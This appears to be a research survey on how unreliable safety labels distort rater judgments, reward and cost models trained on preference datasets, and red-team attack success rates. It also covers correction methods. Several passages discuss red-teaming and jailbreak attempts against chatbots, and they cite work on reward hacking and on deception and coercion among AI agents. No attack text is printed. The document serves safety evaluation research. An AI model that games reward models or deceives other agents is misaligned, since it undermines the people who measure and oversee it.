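Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes later studies that found limits to concept change. Devine and colleagues found the effect when people judged women's body size but not men's. In a 2022 study by Levari, the effect shrank or disappeared when the rarer category came to include more extreme examples. One explanation is that people judge each item by how it ranks among those they have recently seen. A moderately rude reply may look extreme in a stream of mild outputs, but it would look less extreme if the stream included an occasional death threat.

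### Feedback and the direction of the shift

Lyu and colleagues tested the two effects together in one experiment. They had 60 people judge colored dots, excluded eight for unusable responses, and plotted results for 51 of the remaining 52. Half of the first 200 dots were blue, then a tenth of the next 400. Everyone did the task once with feedback after each answer and once without. After blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't. Their ability to distinguish the colors, measured by d-prime, hardly changed, so the difference was mainly in their threshold for calling a dot blue.

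Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who get no feedback notice they keep answering "no", suspect they have become too strict about what counts as blue, and relax their standard. They suggest that people who get feedback instead see that more of their mistakes are false alarms, because there are many more chances to make one, and so answer "yes" less often.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested the same idea in a visual search task where people looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 80% of the displays in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 people who received feedback missed a larger share of the Ts when Ts were rarer. Among the 98 people without feedback, prevalence had no reliable effect on misses, but false alarms increased when Ts were rarer.

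Feedback does not fully explain how rarity affects people's judgments. When Lyu and colleagues repeated their experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had already done the task with feedback showed no concept change when the feedback stopped. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study of fingerprint matching that found more misses with feedback but no shift in either direction without it. The students in Epping and colleagues' reanalysis missed about half of the cancerous cells even though they received no feedback in the main part of the experiment. But they had practiced with feedback, and the researchers told them the share of cancerous cells before each block. Knowing that targets are rare may therefore be enough to cause misses, however people learn it.

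Safety reviewers usually know that serious harm is rare, which suggests they will miss more of it. But they rarely learn immediately whether a label was right, and many of their cases are ambiguous, which suggests they will broaden their idea of harm. Most of the experiments used pictures, whereas reviewers read text and apply a written policy. Epping and colleagues warn that the strength and form of the effect may differ in content moderation, which they did not test.

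More recent labeling studies show that neighboring items can affect judgments of text. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores to texts that followed several highly subjective ones. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar order effects in labeling hate speech. *Judged in Company* (2026) found that AI judges' verdicts, including those on hate speech, depended on which other items were in the same batch. It would also be good to test people this way, by comparing their verdict on each item in a batch with their verdict on the same item alone.

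Such effects can raise or lower agreement. If two raters read outputs in different random orders, some of their disagreement may come from the outputs each has just seen. If they read them in the same order, their judgments may shift together, so they agree more without being more accurate. Raters who move between a queue full of reported abuse and a queue of ordinary traffic may also carry different thresholds from one to the other.

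### Planted cases

A company can test whether its raters judge differently when harm is rare by mixing outputs from the enriched sample into their ordinary work without telling them. As in the mammography study, only the surrounding cases change. If raters flag 90% of the unsafe outputs in the enriched sample but only 70% in ordinary traffic, the figures from the enriched sample are too optimistic. Raters should not see the same case in both settings if they might remember it, so the company can randomly divide similar cases between the two.

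Estimating sensitivity requires a reasonable number of planted cases. If a rater catches 45 out of 50, the 95% interval for sensitivity is 78% to 97%. But 50 planted cases among 1,000 outputs raise the prevalence from 0.1% to almost 5%, which may make raters more alert. To measure ordinary performance, the company has to spread the cases over much more work. It should also exclude the planted cases when it estimates agreement on ordinary outputs, because it chose them itself.

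Planted cases can also improve judgment if raters learn the right answer afterwards. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labeling medical images. Users received feedback on a third of the images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images without feedback, and in either 20% or 50% of those with feedback, depending on the user. Users in the 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

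Some users gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, which made another correction possible. With 20% feedback, the averages of nine people's probabilities, after an adjustment to each person's answers, were systematically too low. About three quarters of the cells with averages between 29% and 43% were in fact cancerous. Epping and colleagues used images with known answers to estimate how far to shift the averages:

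log-odds of corrected probability = α × log-odds of average probability + β

Here α stretches or compresses the probabilities, and β moves them all up or down. After this correction, the group missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of the others. Majority votes based on yes-or-no labels missed 28%. Correcting each person's answers separately, without the group correction, made the results worse, and individuals missed about 58%.

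These are large improvements, but 20% is 200 times a prevalence of 0.1%. At that prevalence, a false-alarm rate of 3% would produce about 3,000 false flags in 100,000 outputs and at most 100 correct ones. A company might accept this if a second reviewer checks every flag, but not if each flag closes a user's account.

Other attempts to reduce misses had less success. Wolfe's team tried seven changes, including pairing people up and making them answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting short bursts with many targets and feedback improved detection, and this also increased false alarms. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues falsely told people they had missed targets. The participants then found more targets but raised more false alarms, and a company that deceived its reviewers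 this way would probably lose their trust.

Planted cases add to the workload, and Lyu and colleagues note that researchers do not yet know how occasional feedback affects people. The cases may also teach reviewers to look only for the kinds of harm that the company thought to plant. But they give reviewers a reason to stay attentive, which may matter more as models improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes an argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that people become harder and more expensive to motivate as AI errors become rarer. A reviewer who almost never finds anything has little to show for careful reading, and planted cases let a company see and reward it.

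### Audits and reporting

Random audits of the outputs that the screen passed over can find kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant, but the audits need to be large. If the raters in the two-stage example had flagged nothing in the audit of 1,000, the estimate of positive agreement would stay at 0.75. But at 95% confidence, there could still be about 295 disagreements among the 99,000 outputs, enough to lower positive agreement to 0.26. To rule out a value below 0.70, the raters would have to audit nearly 22,000 outputs without disagreeing on any.

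Few companies will pay for that, so they should report agreement separately for each stratum, a group of outputs with its own chance of selection. In the example, they would report a positive agreement of 0.75 on the screened outputs, based on 100 outputs with at least one flag, and one disagreement in an audit of 1,000. They would also report the weights, the combined estimate of 0.46, and its interval of 0.17 to 0.74. The figure for the screened outputs shows how well raters agree about what the screen finds, which is useful if they will review only those outputs. A company that wants to claim the same reliability for all its traffic needs the combined estimate, and here the interval is too wide to support the claim.

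## What do unreliable safety labels do to a reward model?

Developers collect safety judgments for training in two formats. In a comparison, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better or safer one. An absolute label is a verdict on a single response, like the safe-or-unsafe labels discussed so far. A reward model usually learns from comparisons, and training adjusts its scores to fit a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

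P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores predict a 50% chance that the rater prefers A, and a score 2 points higher for A predicts an 88% chance.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a separate cost model for harm on both comparisons and absolute labels. The comparisons trained it to rank responses by harm, and the labels trained it to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. The researchers then trained a chatbot to maximize the reward model's score while keeping the cost model's average score under a limit.

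### Thresholds cancel in comparisons

Suppose two raters agree on how severe each response is, but one calls a response unsafe above a severity of 4 and the other above 6.

| | Rater with threshold 4 | Rater with threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Response A (severity 3) | Safe | Safe |
| Response B (severity 5) | Unsafe | Safe |
| Which is more harmful? | B | B |

The raters give B different absolute labels but make the same comparison, because a rater's threshold b cancels out in (5 − b) − (3 − b) = 2. A reward model would learn the same thing from either rater, but a cost model would put its zero line near 4 with the first rater's labels and near 6 with the second's. A chatbot trained against the second cost model could give responses like B without penalty.

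A rater's threshold cancels out only if the same rater judges both responses. If a developer builds pairs from different raters' scores, a response can lose simply because a stricter rater scored it.

Comparisons offer no such protection against construct disagreement. If one rater worries about violence and another about bad medical advice, they will make opposite choices when a pair contains one response with each problem. The psychiatrists who disagreed about whether a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI could also prefer different responses.

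### Pairs with no safe response

Comparisons also do not record whether either response is acceptable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that adding the same constant to both scores leaves the predicted preference unchanged, so a reward model's raw score does not measure absolute quality.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks how to steal classified information from a government database. Both responses recommend deceptive emails, and raters labeled both as severe harm. The raters still had to mark one as less harmful, and a reward model trained only on that comparison would learn to favor that response.

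Such pairs can be very common. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had the language model GPT-4o-mini judge the responses in subsets of PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. Their published percentages imply this breakdown:

| Preferred response | Other response | PKU-SafeRLHF (43,452 pairs) | HH-RLHF (49,388 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
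| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Both responses are unsafe in four out of five PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. This is a much larger problem than raters preferring an unsafe response to a safe one, which happens in only 0.3% of pairs, although Kumar and colleagues call the dataset's safety labels "effectively inverted". PKU-SafeRLHF also labels each response as safe or unsafe, so the pairs with two unsafe responses mislead only developers who treat the preferred response as safe. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the unsafe response in nearly a fifth of the pairs that had exactly one safe response. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to raters choosing the more helpful answer.

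One solution is to let people reject both responses. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds an "outside option" to the choices, and a response gets a positive score only if people are more likely to choose it than the outside option. But this makes the labels depend on each rater's threshold again, because a strict rater will reject both responses more often than a lenient one. The same is true of any format that records whether a response is acceptable.

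### Clinicians' preferences and clinical safety

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested how well preferences track safety in medicine. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 choices between answers from 13 language models, without knowing which model wrote which. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, where −1 or below meant a clinically meaningful failure.

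The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B came second from last in preference but failed in only 6.8%. But the models did not answer the same questions, and some faced more of the difficult cases involving images, which may explain part of the gap.

Elhassan and colleagues ran a fairer test on about 5,160 comparisons, checking each clinician's choice against the same clinician's scores for the two answers. The table is calculated from the rates they report.

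| Score of the preferred answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer's | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues found that when the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians preferred the safer answer 93% of the time, so their preferences seldom contradicted their safety judgments. The 93% may overstate the agreement, since clinicians might have adjusted their scores to fit their preferences. Elhassan and colleagues still conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Its bigger weakness is that when the scores tie, a clinician may prefer the clearer of two harmless answers or the clearer of two dangerous ones, and a reward model would get the same kind of training signal from both choices.

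Elhassan and colleagues also measured how well features of the answers predicted the choices, using a statistic that is 0 for no improvement over guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588. They interpret this to mean that surface features slightly outweighed safety. But all the features together scored only 0.731, much less than the sum of the two scores, so the two groups overlap heavily and the small difference between them is weak evidence about which matters more. Completeness can also be a safety matter, since an incomplete medical answer may leave out a warning. Still, preferred answers tended to be longer, and a reward model could learn to reward length for its own sake.

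### Agreement in preference datasets

In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of responses to provocative prompts, raters agreed less on comparisons than on absolute labels. We might have expected the opposite, because a rater's threshold for calling a response unsafe cancels out when they compare two responses.

| Dataset | Judgment | Sample | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
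| BeaverTails | Safe or unsafe | 333,963 labels, 55% unsafe | Percent agreement | 81.7% |
| BeaverTails | Which response is less harmful | 361,903 comparisons | Percent agreement | 60.9% |
| BeaverTails | Which response is more helpful | 361,903 comparisons | Percent agreement | 62.4% |
| Ali and colleagues | Toxicity, five-point scale | 5,475 ratings of 1,761 responses | Krippendorff's alpha, by rater group | 0.33 to 0.44 |

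The last row comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, for which Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany.

The BeaverTails agreement on absolute labels is about 0.63 after correcting for chance as in Scott's pi. For comparisons of harm, it is about 0.22 if raters could not declare ties. Agreement on comparisons was likely lower in part because the two responses were often about equally harmful. The rules required raters to rank any safe response above any unsafe one, which should have made pairs with one safe and one unsafe response easy to rank. If a fifth of the pairs were mixed in this way and raters agreed on all of them, they agreed on only 51% of the rest.

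Different definitions of harm add to the disagreement. BeaverTails raters judged the question and answer together, so a harmful question followed by a refusal counts as safe. *CourtGuard* (2026) relabeled part of the dataset under a different policy and traced most of the changed labels to this rule and to mismatched categories of harm.

Ji, Hong and colleagues found that trained annotators remained inconsistent, so for PKU-SafeRLHF they showed the annotators labels and explanations suggested by GPT-4. They report that the labels became more consistent, but annotators who see the same wrong suggestion may all accept it.

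*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) directly estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. Two raters who were independently wrong that often would agree on only 52% of pairs. By the same reasoning, the 60.9% agreement in BeaverTails would imply an error rate of about 27%. Both calculations assume that every pair has a correct answer, which is doubtful when raters have different ideas of harm.

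### Majority votes at 1% prevalence

Developers often combine several raters' absolute labels by majority vote. Recall that for a rater with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, only 29% of flags are correct at 1% prevalence. Suppose three such raters label 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two flag an output is

unsafe output: 3 × 0.80² × 0.20 + 0.80³ = 0.896

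safe output: 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012

The majority therefore flags about 90 unsafe outputs and 12 safe ones, so 88% of its flags are correct. The gain comes mostly from removing false flags, because two raters seldom flag the same safe output by accident.

| Labels | Unsafe outputs flagged | Safe outputs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 80 | 198 | 29% |
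| Majority of three, independent errors | 90 | 12 | 88% |
| Majority of three, about half of each rater's false flags shared | 90 | 102 | 47% |
| Majority of three, some harms recognized by few raters | 83 | 12 | 88% |

The third row assumes that all raters share a misconception. They all flag the 1% of safe outputs that contain an alarming but harmless phrase, and they make their other false flags independently. Each rater is as accurate as before, but voting cannot remove an error that everyone makes. A cost model trained on these labels would learn to treat the phrase as dangerous.

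In the last row, 20 of the unsafe outputs contain a harm that each rater has a 30% chance of recognizing, perhaps because it depends on knowing a particular community. Raters flag 92.5% of the other 80, which keeps their average sensitivity at 0.80. A majority of three catches 98% of the familiar harms but 22% of the unfamiliar ones, fewer than a single rater would. A majority of seven catches 13% of the unfamiliar harms. The share of correct flags stays at 88%, so a developer who checks only the flagged outputs would not notice the missed harms.

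*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes earlier work on hate speech that similarly argues that the majority of raters can be systematically wrong about a statement when the people it targets are a minority of the raters.

Comparisons can also let a majority override a minority. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of people slightly prefer one response, valuing it at 1 and the alternative at 0.5, while the other 10% find the first offensive and value it at −10. The first response's average value is −0.1, lower than the alternative's 0.5, but under the Bradley-Terry formula people would still choose it in 56% of comparisons. Collecting every person's choice would not solve this, because a choice does not record how strongly someone objects.

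### Random errors and systematic ones

In many experiments, researchers corrupt the training data on purpose and measure how much worse the reward model performs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard method of swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a fixed share of pairs, chosen at random. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that corrupting simulated comparisons more heavily led to higher and more variable regret, which is the value lost by relying on the learned scores instead of the true ones.

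Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compared two kinds of label error. They trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which raters record how much better one response is than another on a scale from −3 to 3. To introduce errors, they either moved labels by one step or replaced them with random ones. The table gives the results on the safety parts of two benchmarks, which test whether a reward model scores the better response higher.

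| Training labels | RewardBench, safety | RM-Bench, safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.897 | 0.873 |
| All moved one step | 0.853 | 0.878 |
| 25% random | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| 50% random | 0.878 | 0.826 |
| 75% random | 0.743 | 0.815 |
| 100% random | 0.480 | 0.398 |

The models tolerated a surprising amount of random error. A random label from the seven-point scale still favors the right response three times in seven. With half of the labels replaced with random ones, about 71% of those that originally favored one response would still favor it, and only 21% would favor the other. These errors mostly average out because they are unrelated to the content of the responses.

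When unsafe outputs are rare, random errors damage absolute labels more than comparisons. If a developer flips a random 2% of correct comparisons, 98% are still right. But if 1% of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, flipping a random 2% of correct absolute labels marks 198 safe outputs as "unsafe" and leaves that label on 98 unsafe ones, so only about a third of the "unsafe" labels are correct. A cost model could still learn to rank outputs correctly, but it would need many more examples.

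Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-step changes systematic and compare them to raters with wrong thresholds. But they chose the direction of each change at random, whereas a strict rater errs in the same direction every time. A one-step change also never reverses a preference, and at most turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. The small effect is therefore weak evidence about real differences in strictness, and no evidence about differences over what counts as harm.

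Real labeling errors also depend on the content being labeled. *CleanRM* (2026) gives the example of annotators who may prefer a response that isn't the better one because they value emotional validation. More labels from the same annotators would repeat this error instead of averaging it out. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* adds that training a chatbot against the reward model amplifies such errors, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

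Ali and colleagues tested the effect of real differences between raters by training chatbots separately on equal numbers of ratings from women and men. The men had rated the same responses as less toxic. Across seven models, toxicity scores were 0.035 lower after training on women's ratings than on men's. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the 0.242 reduction from training on everyone's ratings. The study shows that raters' standards can carry over into a chatbot's behavior, but not whether this happened because the women were stricter or because they had a different idea of toxicity.

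### Remedies

The simplest noise-aware loss assumes that a known share e of comparisons is reversed. It replaces the Bradley-Terry probability with

P(label favors A) = e + (1 − 2e) × σ(score of A − score of B)

When e is 10%, the model never has to predict a label with more than 90% confidence, so a few wrong labels change its scores less. This works when labels are reversed at random, but not when errors are concentrated in one kind of content. *CleanRM* instead uses a small set of clean labels to correct training on the noisy ones. Its success depends on who supplies the clean labels, because the method would treat any misconception they share as correct.

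Another approach is to drop doubtful pairs. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted HH-RLHF pairs into robust, ambiguous and non-robust ones. Reward models trained on the robust pairs generalized better, as did chatbots trained with those reward models. But some ambiguous pairs may involve harms that only a few raters recognize, and dropping those pairs would discard these raters' judgments, as a majority vote would.

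Absolute labels can also be used to correct comparisons. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, a method that reverses any pair in which the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe. By the breakdown above, this would change 1.8% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 0.3% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, but it would not change the 82% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with two unsafe responses. Kumar and colleagues also removed those pairs, keeping only the ones with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. All their main experiments used the filtered data, so the results do not show how much the filtering helped.

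Soft labels keep the split between raters. If two of three raters flag an output, the model learns a target of 0.67 instead of "unsafe". *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* cites a 2021 survey which found that soft labels generally improve calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For the harm that 30% of raters recognize, a well-trained model would predict a flag rate of about 30%, compared with 2% for an ordinary safe output. A developer could then set a cutoff between the two.

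Ali and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of ways to handle disagreement, training chatbots on the same toxicity ratings combined in five ways.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but the methods they compared also used different amounts of data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, so training only on full agreement would have left around 260 of the 1,761, while keeping every rating gave 5,475 training labels. Comparing the average rating with the first rater's is fairer, because each gives one label per response. The average did much better. It reflects every rater's judgment, including that of a minority who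 found a response very toxic. GPT-4o-mini scored the results and had 85% agreement with human experts, so the way it scores toxicity may have influenced the ranking.

Rater-specific models predict each person's label separately. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* cites work in which these models recovered minority views that a majority vote had lost. But the models need many labels from each person, which is a problem when harm is rare. At 1% prevalence, a rater who labels 1,000 outputs sees only about ten unsafe ones. With the accuracy assumed earlier, that rater would flag eight of them and 20 safe outputs. That is too few to show much about what the rater considers harmful.

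When unsafe outputs are rare, adjudication, in which a specialist settles doubtful cases, takes relatively little work. In the example where few raters recognize some harms, a specialist who reviewed every output flagged by at least one of three raters would read about 675 of the 10,000. A specialist who made no mistakes would catch 93 of the 100 unsafe outputs, compared with 83 under a majority vote, and would leave no false flags. The specialist should review unanimous flags as well as split ones, because raters who share a misconception make the same errors. The other seven unsafe outputs would enter the training data as safe, because no rater flagged them and so the specialist never saw them.

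## What do unreliable labels do to red-team results?

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of their attempts to provoke harmful output that an evaluator labels successful. Developers use these rates to compare models and to check whether a new version is safer than the old one. Labeling errors can hide a real difference between two models, create a false one, or make the more dangerous model look safer.

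### Who decides whether an attack worked

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic project in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get chatbots to say harmful things. The instructions did not define harm, and the crowdworkers rated the success of each of their own attempts from 0 to 4. They reported success about 35% of the time. Three reviewers then rated a sample of 1,000 conversations on the same scale.

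The choice of evaluator changed one of the main findings. Scores from a model trained on the attackers' comparisons of responses indicated that chatbots trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

Many studies now use a language model to score harm on a scale, and the researchers choose which score counts as a success. When Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o score 1,040 responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

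### How label errors distort a success rate

An observed success rate is a flag rate, so it combines correct and false flags:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

For a rater with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the formula gives these values:

| True success rate | Correct flags | False flags | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
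| 1% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 32% | 1.2% | 33% |
| 60% | 48% | 0.8% | 49% |

The rater's errors multiply every difference between true rates by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.78 here. A gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 16 and is still obvious. When the true rates are 0.5% and 1%, false flags add about two percentage points to both measured rates, so a model that is twice as easy to attack appears only 16% worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need about 4,700 attempts per model with perfect labels and about 26,000 with this rater.

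Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that errors of this kind make low rates look higher and high rates look lower. For this rater, the two effects cancel at a true rate of about 9%.

False flags do more damage when researchers give an attack many tries and count it as successful if any response is harmful. If a rater wrongly flags 2% of safe responses and the errors are independent, the rater has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50 safe responses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a study that reported 89% success for a method with 392 responses per request and 31% for a method with only one. Even with perfect labels, an attack with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent responses.

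### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for errors in medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the observed rate of 2.8%, this is (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.78, or 1%.

The correction works well if the researcher knows the specificity almost exactly. A researcher who believed it was 0.99 instead of 0.98 would get a corrected rate of 2.3%, and one who believed it was 0.97 would get −0.3%, which is impossible.

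*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) includes a real example with HIV tests. Of 225 pregnant women, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowered this rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which the researchers estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected rate would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and −1.0% if two had.

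Red teams have the same problem. If a researcher estimates the rater's specificity from 1,000 outputs known to be safe, uncertainty in that estimate alone leaves a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points around a true rate of 1%. A margin of that size would hardly matter if the true rate were 40%. Reducing the standard error from this source to 0.1 percentage points would take about 32,000 safe outputs.

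Lee and colleagues propose estimating an automated judge's errors from outputs that people have also labeled. They recommend labeling more of whichever kind of output, safe or unsafe, contributes most to the uncertainty. At low success rates, this is usually the safe outputs. Their method treats the human labels as correct, so it does not account for raters' mistakes.

When successes are rare, it is often easier to have a specialist check every flag than to estimate how many are false. In 10,000 attempts with a true rate of 1%, the rater flags only 278 outputs. If the specialist makes no mistakes, the rates for the two models become 0.4% and 0.8%, which restores the twofold difference. Both rates are too low because the rater missed a fifth of the harmful outputs, but this lowers both by the same proportion if the rater's sensitivity is the same for both models.

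### Different panels for different models

Companies often hire a new panel of raters when they test a new model. Suppose one panel is lenient, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.995, and another is strict, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98.

| True success rate | Rate from the lenient panel | Rate from the strict panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 4.6% |

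If both models have a true rate of 1%, the one rated by the strict panel looks more than twice as dangerous. If the true rate is instead 3% for the model rated by the lenient panel and still 1% for the other, the more dangerous model looks slightly safer.

A crossed assignment prevents this by having every rater label outputs from every model, so a strict rater raises every model's measured rate. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used this design. Each of 17 pairs of students gave the same prompts to three small language models and rated all three responses. The pairs judged 58%, 61% and 49% of the models' responses harmful, and differences in strictness between pairs cannot explain the gaps. But each pair gave a single agreed rating, so nobody can calculate how often the students disagreed.

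If a full crossing is impractical, both panels can label a shared set of outputs so that the researcher can adjust for the difference in their strictness. Ganguli and colleagues instead assigned attackers to models at random, which balances strictness on average. Random assignment works best when many people contribute equally, but about 50 of their attackers made 80% of the attempts. Their main results did not change in a reanalysis that accounted for this imbalance.

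Crossing raters with models does not help if a rater makes different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and a judge labels about 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the observed success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second.

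Wan and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. Their researcher's labels gave success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, because it caught 17 of the 22 harmful responses from Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 from Llama 3. Most of the Llama 3 responses it missed were fake news, fake reviews and other misinformation. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, mainly because it flagged Llama 3's refusals to explain how to make bombs or weapons. Someone using only the HarmBench classifier could have concluded that Llama 3 was less vulnerable than Llama 2, while someone using only OpenAI's tool could have concluded the reverse.

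Researchers therefore need to estimate an evaluator's errors separately for each model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when they don't, using AI judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Correcting for the judge's errors involves dividing by this number, and dividing by 0.09 multiplies any mistake in the estimated error rates by about 11. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models produced a confident but wrong estimate of which model was more accurate.

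### Agreement among red-team raters

Ganguli and colleagues found that people often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Fleiss' kappa was 0.32 when the attacker and the three reviewers used the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted only a 3 or 4 as a success, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. If about 35% of the sample counted as successes, as in the attackers' own ratings, a kappa of 0.55 means two reviewers would disagree on about one conversation in five. When one reviewer saw a success, another would agree about 71% of the time.

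Agreement was lower still in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which studied persuasion, deception and coercion among AI agents. Two raters read 53 transcripts and answered yes-or-no questions about each. They agreed on 68% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.27, which implies that about 32% of answers were the less common one. The raters also checked whether an automated scorer had classified passages correctly. They agreed on 76% of these checks, with a kappa of 0.14, which implies that they rejected about 17% of the classifications and that when one rater rejected a classification, the other also rejected it only 28% of the time.

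Raters agree more when they judge something simpler than harm. In *JailMeter* (2026), three raters judged whether each response completely answered a malicious question, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.86. At that kappa, two raters would disagree on about 7% of all responses if half were complete answers, and on about 1.3% if 5% were. The paper takes the high kappa as confirmation that its criterion is objective, but the agreement does not show that the labels measure danger, because a complete answer can be harmless.

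### Eight chatbots, two panels

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) report agreement separately for each model in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. They sent the same 726 attack prompts to four chatbots that can read images, and later to the chatbots' successors. Raters scored each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). The first panel had 17 raters and the second had 12, and each response received 12 to 16 ratings on average. Nearly everyone on a panel rated every response, so comparisons between chatbots within a panel use mostly the same raters.

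| Chatbot | Panel | Ratings above 1 | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 raters | 19% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen Omni | 12 raters | 34% | 67% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 17 raters | 39% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Pixtral 12B | 17 raters | 62% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Pixtral Large | 12 raters | 55% | 46% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 raters | 19% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
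| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 17 raters | 11% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 12 raters | 27% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

For GPT-5 and the two Claude models, alpha is so low that a single rating gives little information about which responses were more harmful, although Ford and colleagues call reliability generally strong and AC2 supports this. Prevalence alone can't explain the low alphas, because GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same share of ratings above 1 but very different alphas. One reason is that raters find it harder to separate mild harm from none, and more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings above 1 were only "mildly harmful", compared with about a fifth of GPT-4o's.

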